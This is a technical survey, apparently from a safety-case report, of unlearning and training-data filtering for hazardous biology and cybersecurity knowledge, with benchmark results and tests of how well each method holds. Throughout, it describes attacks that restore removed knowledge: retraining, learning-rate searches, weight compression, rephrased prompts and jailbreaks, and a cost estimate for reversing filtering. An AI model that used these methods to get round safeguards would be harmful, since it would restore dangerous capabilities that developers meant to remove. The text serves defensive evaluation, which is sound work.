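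RMU changes very little of the network. Li and colleagues found that adjusting the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it was enough. They took the forget set from scientific papers for biology and from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. They had prepared collections of ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set can reteach the model the same material. The drawback was that the model also got worse at introductory virology and computer security.

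### Erasure of Language Memory

A random target doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, object that a model can become incoherent when someone raises the forgotten subject. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), gives the model a definite set of probabilities to imitate:

$$P_{\text{target}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

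$P(X)$ is the original model's probability for the text $X$. The prompt $c_+$ introduces the text as a novice's work, and $c_-$ introduces it as an expert's. The number $\eta$ (eta) controls the strength of the change. If a technical term has a probability of 0.8 after the expert prompt and 0.1 after the novice prompt, then with $\eta = 1$ its target probability is an eighth of the original, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

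ELM trains the model to match these targets on hazardous text and its own original probabilities on other text. For smaller models, an optional third loss keeps their writing fluent. ELM changes the model only through small matrices added to its early layers.

### WMDP and the original results

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024. The test covers three domains. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods for working with viruses. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to using a weapon.

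A public exam on how to build weapons would help attackers. The academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions therefore asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step or a single component. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and specialists removed any they considered too sensitive. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in the first version.

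Every question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25 per cent. The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write out an answer.

Li and colleagues applied RMU only to the biology and cybersecurity domains because they were unsure whether unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. They measured such damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing also scores 25 per cent on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

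| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Unlearning lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 38.7 points to 6.2, a loss of 84 per cent. Its MMLU score fell by one point. The best of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr lowered the biology score only to 43.8 per cent, and MMLU fell to 51.2.

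ELM did about as well as RMU on Zephyr. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, the model scored 29.7 in biology after ELM and 30.5 after RMU, and it wrote more fluently about the forgotten subjects after ELM. RMU did much worse on Llama 3 8B, where the biology score fell only from 71.2 to 49.4 and MMLU fell from 62.1 to 40.1. This suggests that RMU needs careful tuning for each model, although Gandikota and colleagues were promoting ELM as a rival method.

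Researchers still rely on this set-up. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new method on WMDP and compares it with RMU, using Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. Much of the evidence about unlearning on WMDP therefore comes from models far weaker than the frontier models that safety cases are meant to address.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. As with any proxy task, a low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge when the model has been unlearned, especially because Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers that the question writers had used.

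They did have one check on this. They had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models scored similarly on these and the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The forgetting therefore reached beyond the published exam. But the private questions came from the same writing process and presumably draw on much the same literature, so this is weak evidence about practical skills.

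### Removal and suppression

After RMU, a model no longer picks the right answers to multiple-choice questions about the dangerous topic. The same score can result from removal, where training takes the information out of the weights, or from suppression, where the information stays in the weights but training disrupts how the model gets from the question to the answer.

Deeb and Roger give removal a precise definition. They take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine training the same model in a world where the answer was 1949 and every document gave that year. The two models would have slightly different weights. An unlearning method has removed the fact only if, after unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which world the model came from. In symbols:

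$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big) = 0$$

$Y$ is the correct answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, so it works better for dates than for much of biology.

It also shows that a developer can suppress an answer too strongly. Suppose gradient difference makes 1948 so unlikely that the model always chooses 1949. The model would score zero, but anyone who knew how it had been trained could find the right answer by reversing its choice. On a test with four options, a score well below 25 per cent therefore suggests that information has survived. Removing the information would produce a score of 25 per cent, but suppressing it can produce the same score.

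None of the four methods measures the information in the weights. Gradient difference and NPO lower the probabilities of particular texts. ELM trains the model to write like a novice, which a model that still has the knowledge could also do. RMU changes weights in only three layers, so whatever the other layers stored about viruses is still there.

Li and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations, to look for hidden knowledge in models after RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is good evidence that the answers no longer appear in the activations in a simple form, but probes don't examine the weights that produce those activations. Deeb and Roger tested the weights more directly. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, and this restored at least 88 per cent of the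 original accuracy on other, unrelated forgotten facts, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Some methods aim only to suppress dangerous capabilities. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the weights from those that act while the model is running, for example by altering the user's input or editing activations. The second group leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the extra step.

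Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why methods that change the weights so often suppress capabilities rather than remove them. They recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous text and found that most of the variation from token to token lay along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly shifted the activations along these directions and left the minor ones nearly unchanged. Retraining the model often reversed more than 90 per cent of the shift along the dominant directions, but much less of the shift along the minor ones.

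Their simplified theory predicts how much of the shift in a given direction an attacker will undo:

$$\text{share recovered} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

$\sigma^2$ is the amount of variation along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant (unrelated to the $c$ in RMU). If one direction has 100 times as much variation as another, retraining that undoes 90 per cent of the shift along the first will undo only about 2 per cent along the second. Unlearning thus has most of its effect along high-variation directions, where an attacker can reverse it with the least retraining.

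The theory seems to be only part of the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues redirected RMU towards the minor directions, retraining still restored almost as much cybersecurity knowledge as it did after ordinary RMU. Redirecting RMU helped considerably more when combined with a technique that filters the dominant directions out of the gradient.

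## What tests of an unlearned model can prove

A developer can't tell from a low exam score whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. The developer can find out more by asking about the subject in other ways, compressing the weights, and training the model further to see whether the knowledge comes back. Each of these tests is generally harder to pass than the one before, and passing it supports a stronger claim.

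| Test | What the tester does | Claim that a pass could support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Gives the model a fixed exam, such as WMDP | The model answers these questions, in this format, no better than by guessing | A different wording gets the answer |
| Varied questioning | Rephrases and translates the questions, changes their format and tries jailbreaks | People who can only send prompts are unlikely to get the knowledge with similar effort | A prompt nobody tried works, or a thief retrains the weights |
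| Compression | Rounds the weights to save memory, then repeats the questions | The unlearning also holds for the compressed copies that many people run | A user retrains the model |
| Further training | Trains the model on a stated budget, then repeats the questions | Restoring the knowledge costs more than that budget | An attacker uses other settings, or the model passed only because it is broken |

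The ranking is rough, because each test can catch problems that the others miss. A model might resist retraining and still answer a question in French that it fails to answer in English. A developer that relies on the test in the last row of the table also needs the other three.

### Exams and varied questions

Deeb and Roger treat direct questioning as a test of ordinary use. It measures how often a model reveals unlearned material to people who aren't trying to get around the unlearning. A benchmark is good enough for this, and other researchers can easily repeat it.

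Attackers will try other wordings, and Deeb and Roger describe earlier work where this succeeded. Researchers recovered facts about the world of Harry Potter from a model trained to forget them, in one case just by changing the format of the questions. Hand-written jailbreaks also extracted hazardous information from a model that had been unlearned with RMU and had withstood many automated attacks, so a tester who ran only the automated attacks would have been too confident.

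If the developer hosts the model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, questioning the model in varied ways is the test closest to what a real attacker can do. The result means little unless the developer also reports the testing effort, such as how many people tried, for how long, and in which languages. A week of testing by two people is weak evidence about what thousands of users will find in a year.

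### Why no list of questions is enough

Asking an unlearned model more questions gives better evidence that it has lost a skill, but can't prove it. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify such a loss. A black-box test looks only at the model's outputs, and a deterministic test uses no randomness, although each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones.

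Their proof takes any such test that approves at least one model without the skill, and builds a second model that has some of the skill and also passes:

1. Start with the model that has really lost the skill, and list every input the tester tried.
2. The inputs lie on a continuous range and the tester tried only finitely many, so there is a gap between two neighbouring inputs.
3. Add a few units to the network that have no effect except inside the gap, where they bring the skill back.
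4. The new model gives the same answer as the old one to every question the tester asked. The tester therefore asks the same questions and reaches the same verdict.

Three simple units are enough for step 3. Let $\rho(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and let $c$ be the middle of the gap and $w$ half its width. The units together produce:

$$\text{tent}(x) = \beta\,\big[\rho(x - c + w) - 2\rho(x - c) + \rho(x - c - w)\big]$$

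With $\beta = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $w = 0.1$, the result is 0 at $x = 0.4$, rises to 0.1 at $x = 0.5$, falls back to 0 at $x = 0.6$ and stays there. The network's designer can make this bump narrow enough to fit between the tester's inputs. In one example, a small network passed tests on a grid of 40,401 inputs and on 300 random ones, but the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide.

Someone built that network on purpose, but ordinary training can produce the same problem. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 small networks with four or five inputs each, then disabled the part of each network responsible for a skill. Three of the networks passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random inputs but still had the skill somewhere.

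The theorem concerns continuous inputs, whereas language models receive text, and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. This makes little practical difference, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, and a tester will always leave almost all of them untried.

The theorem also doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random. Such testers can't prove that a skill is gone either, but they can put an upper limit on the share of inputs where it survives. Uddin and colleagues tried two million random inputs on the networks that had kept the skill and never found it. They could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it survived on fewer than 1.5 in a million inputs. This is reassuring about accidents, since an ordinary user is unlikely to stumble on so rare an input. It is much less reassuring about attackers, who search for the prompts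 that work and share them.

### Proof in place of testing

The theorem also doesn't cover a tester who can examine the weights, so Uddin and colleagues can offer certificates of removal. They give the network's exact weights to a solver, a program that either proves no input in a chosen region triggers the skill or returns an input that does. They also prove that a second skill survives, which shows that the network hasn't simply stopped working. For networks the solver can't handle, they calculate limits on how much the output can change. This method sometimes fails to prove a true claim but never proves a false claim.

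The largest of the certified networks has two layers and 64 activations per token at each layer, while real language models have thousands. Its certificate covers changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, up to a distance of 0.0091. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times as far, so a certificate for one prompt doesn't extend to the same prompt with one word changed. For some of the smaller networks, the proofs cover every possible sequence of tokens.

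A certificate also requires a rule for deciding whether any given output shows the skill. Uddin and colleagues chose skills that have such a rule, like adding two numbers. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether any given answer would help someone make a dangerous virus, and the researchers accept that their work is only a proof of concept.

Even a certificate for a full-sized model would cover only the weights that the solver examined. Uddin and colleagues cite another impossibility result: a tester who only queries a model from outside can't tell a robust model from one in which a single harmless round of fine-tuning would bring the bad behaviour back. The developer has to test what happens when the weights change, both for open-weight models and for hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

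### Compression

The mildest common change is compression. Running a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers and users often store each weight less precisely. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them.

Rounding a model's weights to 4-bit values can reverse unlearning. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain that unlearning usually spreads its effect over billions of weights, so each one changes very little. They estimate that the smallest gap between neighbouring 4-bit values in Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.00084, and the changes made by the existing methods they tested were 47 to 828 times smaller. A weight that moves by a hundredth of the gap will usually round to the same value, so most of the changes disappear.

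How much knowledge returns is less clear. Sadhu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found up to 83 per cent recovery after 4-bit compression. Their own tests on WMDP biology found much smaller gains, which the abstract of *Forgetting That Sticks* puts at up to 5 percentage points and the introduction at 6 to 7. A gain of a few points wouldn't turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, but a user can cause it by accident, without any hazardous data or training.

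Some unlearning methods survived compression because they had so little effect that compression had almost nothing to restore. Across 94 experiments with existing methods, Sadhu and colleagues found that the gentler ones, including NPO at standard settings, lowered the score on the forgotten subject by an average of only 1.6 points.

Their own method, MANSU, makes fewer but larger changes. The developer finds the parts of the network that contribute most to answers about the unwanted subject, trains only those parts, and avoids the weights that matter most for other subjects. The developer then enlarges any change that rounding would otherwise erase. On Llama 3.1 8B, compression lowered the biology score by another 4 points instead of raising it, and MMLU stayed within 3 points of the original.

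Sadhu and colleagues also check whether those parts of the network still produce the answers after unlearning. On their scale, 0 means the parts work as before and about 1 means they no longer do. MANSU scored 1.14, but a version that changed randomly chosen parts of the same size scored 0.74. A high score is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has disabled the right parts, and Sadhu and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

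The effects of compression are easy to test. Even for a hosted model, a developer that compresses the version customers use should test the compressed version, so that the safety case describes the model in use.

### The held-out-facts test

Further training is a harder test, but the result can be difficult to interpret. If an unlearned model's score recovers, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught the model the subject again. Counting the training steps doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows in advance how many steps new learning should take.

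In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a way to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years in which various events of the twentieth century took place.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157.
4. Retrain the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
5. Test it on the fifth group.

A model can't infer the year of one event from the year of another. So if retraining on the other facts improves its answers on the fifth group, those answers must already have been in the weights, and the retraining undid whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

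Deeb and Roger also retrain the original model in the same way, in case the training improves exam technique. They then compare the two:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group, after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group, after retraining}}$$

If the original model scores 75 per cent and the unlearned one 66 per cent, the recovery rate is 88 per cent. On an exam with four options per question, a model that knew none of the answers would score about 25 per cent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 33 per cent. A rate well above zero therefore does not prove hidden knowledge, but 88 per cent is far higher than guessing could produce.

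They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, to make sure they were testing knowledge rather than a particular format. Besides the historical dates, they used WMDP questions and groups of MMLU subjects. For facts from pre-training, every method that kept the model useful had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) similarly concluded that the unlearning methods of the time largely obscured hazardous knowledge rather than erasing it.

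These results are two years old and apply to the methods of 2024, but the test is still useful. A failure is more conclusive than a pass. If retraining brings back the held-out facts, the model still had the knowledge. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too weak to uncover it. A method that makes a model hard to train in general could pass without removing any knowledge.

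The test also suits isolated facts better than practical skills. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same piece of information. A model trained to diagnose four failed experiments may learn something that helps it diagnose a fifth, so its improvement wouldn't show that the skill had been hidden.

Test results also depend on how the model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then applied unlearning to remove them. They concluded that tests on recently added facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training. The same caution applies to results on TOFU's invented authors.

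### Targeted removal, collateral damage and collapse

A model can also fail to relearn a subject because unlearning has wrecked the model. To detect this, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares the model's weights before and after unlearning on three collections of text: one about the unwanted subject, one about neighbouring subjects that the model should still know, and one of general text. For WMDP, the neighbouring text is ordinary material from biology and computing.

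For each weight $\theta_i$, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to a small change in that weight, averaged over the texts $x$ in a collection $C$:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They put these values in a long list, $F$, and calculate how far the list moves when unlearning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$:

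$$\text{shift}(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

If a model had only two weights and their sensitivities changed from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the list would move by 0.5, which is 10 per cent of its original length of 5.

Ataee and Triantafillou then sort the results into four classes. They class unlearning as having no real effect if all three shifts are below 1.5 per cent, and as globally destructive if general text shifted at least three quarters as much as the unwanted subject or its neighbours, whichever shifted more. Otherwise, they call it partially localized if the unwanted subject shifted more than its neighbours, and collateral dominant if it didn't.

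They applied 12 methods to four models. The table gives one example of each class from Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. The last column gives how many percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects came back after a fixed amount of retraining.

| Class | Example | Shift, unwanted subject | Shift, neighbouring subjects | Shift, general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | −0.2 to 0.6 (whole class) |
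| Partially localized | RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 27.4 |
| Collateral dominant | Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 30.2 |
| Globally destructive | Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 0 to 1.2 (three methods) |

The last column is misleading on its own. ATU and gradient ascent appear to resist retraining only because ATU left the knowledge in place, so there was nothing to regain, and gradient ascent damaged the model too badly for it to recover. RMU and its adaptive version made the model forget without ruining it, but retraining brought back much of the lost knowledge.

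RMU was the only one of the 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou classed as partially localized on this model, and it wasn't very precise. It cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48 per cent of the original score, and on the neighbouring subjects of virology, college biology and computer security by 28 per cent. The margin of error for those subjects is more than one percentage point for both RMU and adaptive RMU, so another sample of text might have reversed their classes.

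The class also depends on the model. RMU was collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and had no real effect on Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on a small model will work on a large one.

Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift is evidence that the model changed, but does not prove removal. The measurements work best as a check on other tests. If a developer reports that a model withstood retraining, a reviewer can use the measurements to check whether the model had forgotten anything before it was retrained, and whether it still works.

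### Slower relearning

Some newer methods hold up better when a tester retrains the model. Xiao and colleagues used the held-out-facts test on their Minor Components method. Their theory about high-variation directions predicts which effects of unlearning are easiest to reverse. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking, an older method, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. CIR filters the dominant directions out of the gradient.

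| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and Minor Components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The full combination kept the score within 7 points of guessing, and MMLU fell only from 65.1 to 64.7. This is a large improvement on MLP Breaking alone, where almost all the knowledge came back. Most of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier technique, which lowered the final score by 18.6 points. Minor Components lowered it by another 5.6 points. The result is good evidence that these methods withstand this amount of retraining, but it doesn't show how they would perform against a longer or different attack.

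*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method meant to make the retraining itself less effective. Gradient descent makes fast progress when the loss falls steeply, so BECON trains the model to sit on a plateau, where a small step in the attacker's preferred direction hardly lowers the loss on hazardous text. It also gives the loss very different curvature in different directions, which tends to slow training further.

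One study added BECON to NPO and unlearned biology in Zephyr-7B. It measured success by "unlearning effectiveness", which is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP biology, so a model that guesses at random would score about 0.75.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Three epochs (passes through the training data) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 60 training examples | 0.37 | 0.64 |

After retraining on 60 examples, NPO's score fell from 0.74 to 0.37, which is an accuracy of 63 per cent, about what Zephyr scored in Li and colleagues' tests before any unlearning. With BECON, accuracy after the same retraining was 36 per cent. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues didn't use the held-out-facts test, so their result shows how hard it is to recover the knowledge but not whether it was still in the weights before retraining.

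In other experiments, Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker more time. They used BECON to protect Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on harmful instructions. The model gave harmful answers 1 per cent of the time after 5 epochs, 3 per cent after 10, 27 per cent after 20 and 50 per cent after 50. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, also weakened the protection. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON also lowered the model's score on ARC, a test of school science, from 76 to 72 per cent.

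### Searching over learning rates

How well an unlearned model resists retraining can depend almost entirely on the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) unlearned Llama 3.1 8B with various methods, then retrained each version on WMDP biology at five learning rates. They counted the steps until the model answered more than 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and stopped after 510 steps if it hadn't. TAR, in the last row of the table, was designed specifically to resist retraining.

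| Method | Score before retraining | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48% | 61% after 93 steps | 61% after 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 61% after 120 steps | 67% after 20 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 65% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 63% after 46 steps |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 44% after 510 steps | 62% after 50 steps |
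| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 62% after 66 steps |

None of the existing unlearning methods that Rosati and colleagues tried withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the learning rate. TAR failed within 66 steps at the highest rate, but a tester who used only the lowest rate would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

The original model also improved, from 48 to 61 per cent in as few as 10 steps, so the training taught the models something as well as restoring what they had lost. That would be a serious flaw in evidence that knowledge is gone from the weights, for which the held-out-facts test is better. But the source of the knowledge hardly matters to a claim about what an attacker can achieve. At the highest rate, the unlearned models in the table needed only two to seven times as many steps as the original, which is a negligible obstacle for anyone able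 to fine-tune a model.

Rosati and colleagues published their results in February 2026, before the Minor Components method and BECON appeared, so those methods might do better. But a developer can't support a claim of lasting removal with one successful test at one learning rate. It should search for the settings that recover the most knowledge and report the worst result, along with the range of settings it tried, the number of steps and the training data. The claim in the safety case then covers only attackers who stay within those limits.

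Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef, which makes a model unstable under ordinary training without removing any knowledge. It rescales a few layers and adds others that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. When they applied SpecDef strongly enough to a model that had already been through unlearning, training at every learning rate they tried ruined the model before it could relearn the biology.

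Rosati and colleagues then proved that, for a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training, an attacker who understands the defence can undo it with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse, and don't claim that it would stop a skilled attacker with enough computing power.

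## Removing a capability by filtering training data or isolating parts of the model

Retraining can often undo unlearning because much of the dangerous knowledge remains in the model after unlearning. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never sees the dangerous material, or confine what the model learns from that material to a few weights and delete those weights later.

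An attacker can recover less from a model that never learned something than from one that unlearned it. When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, the models also recovered other forgotten facts. A model that never saw those other facts can't recover them this way, so the attacker has to find text that contains each one and train the model on it. Such a model also meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because its weights would be the same if the facts were different.

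This reasoning assumes that the filter removed every document containing the answer. It works best for arbitrary facts such as dates, since a model trained on a lot of chemistry may be able to predict a reaction that none of its training documents described. As with unlearning, the developer still has to show how much effort an attacker would need to teach the model the subject.

### Filtering documents

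O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some of them on data without text about dangerous biology. They published the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The full filter works as follows:

1. A large language model reads 24,453 documents from the WMDP forget set for biology and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
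2. Software searches every training document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it scores as hazardous.

The word search alone cleared about 92 per cent of the documents, so the classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

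O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. It removed between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents, many of them presumably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier itself catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

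The filtered models did poorly on WMDP biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the researchers added after training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues' four attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, or 8.5 chip-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to 10 and assume a price of $5 per chip-hour, so one attack costs about $50. They also assume that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model and already has a suitable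 collection of text. Given this estimate, Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, went too far when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

*Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that filtering withstands retraining better than the alternatives it tested. However, a safety case has to compare the attack with the retraining a real attacker could do. By that measure, 10,000 steps is not many, and they used about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as the original training. The models were also fairly weak, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half the WMDP biology questions correctly.

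### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. A classifier scored each document for harm, and the researchers discarded those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The new model answered 30.8 per cent of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7 per cent for a similar model trained on unfiltered data.

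A fall of 2.9 points sounds small, but both scores have to be measured from the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by about one third. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true cut could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 41 per cent if both scores were off by that much in opposite directions. The filtered model did not do significantly worse in general knowledge, coding or prose, but the mathematics results were noisy.

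The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues describe its size only as "medium", and they did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the third that filtering removed. The study shows that a company can filter weapons knowledge out of its data without obviously damaging the model, but it does not support claims about attackers who can change the weights.

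Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can still filter training data poorly. They compared six methods on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model given a written definition of harmful content. Running it on the whole training set was too expensive, so they used it as a second check after a cheaper classifier. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect the reason is that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. A developer that cites its classifier's accuracy in a safety case should therefore measure that accuracy on real training data and still test the model.

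### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is hazardous, and a model can learn a surprising amount from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents, learned some French from short quotations in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

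They needed a classifier that could label a single word in context, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program. To get training labels, they used a tool that breaks down another model's activations into features people can describe, such as "references to health". They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained the classifier on these labels and ran it over the rest of the data.

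Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the result. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the original token never reaches the model.

On medical text, the largest model trained with token filtering did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered the score in biology but not in other subjects.

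Rathi and Radford then retrained the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. The advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two studies used different subjects, models and comparison methods, and medicine probably appears in more ordinary documents than dangerous virology does.

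Token removal also worked well with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer of a hosted model could therefore combine token removal with refusals, although anyone who can fine-tune the model can still attack both.

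### Filtering viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, studied models that work with proteins instead of language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. They help researchers design drugs and vaccines, but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

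The researchers followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. The strictest of their four filters removed 4.8 per cent of the database, covering all viral proteins and their close relatives. The narrowest removed 0.11 per cent, covering only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

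They tested each model in three ways:

- **Hidden letters.** With the strictest filter, the loss of the 650-million-weight model rose by 0.161 on viral proteins and changed by no more than 0.006 on other proteins. The narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, so removing about 42 times as many proteins increased the effect only 1.6 times.
- **Mutations.** The model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory results. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match. Filtering all viral proteins lowered the 3-billion-weight model's correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed it on others. Models below 650 million weights showed no clear effect.
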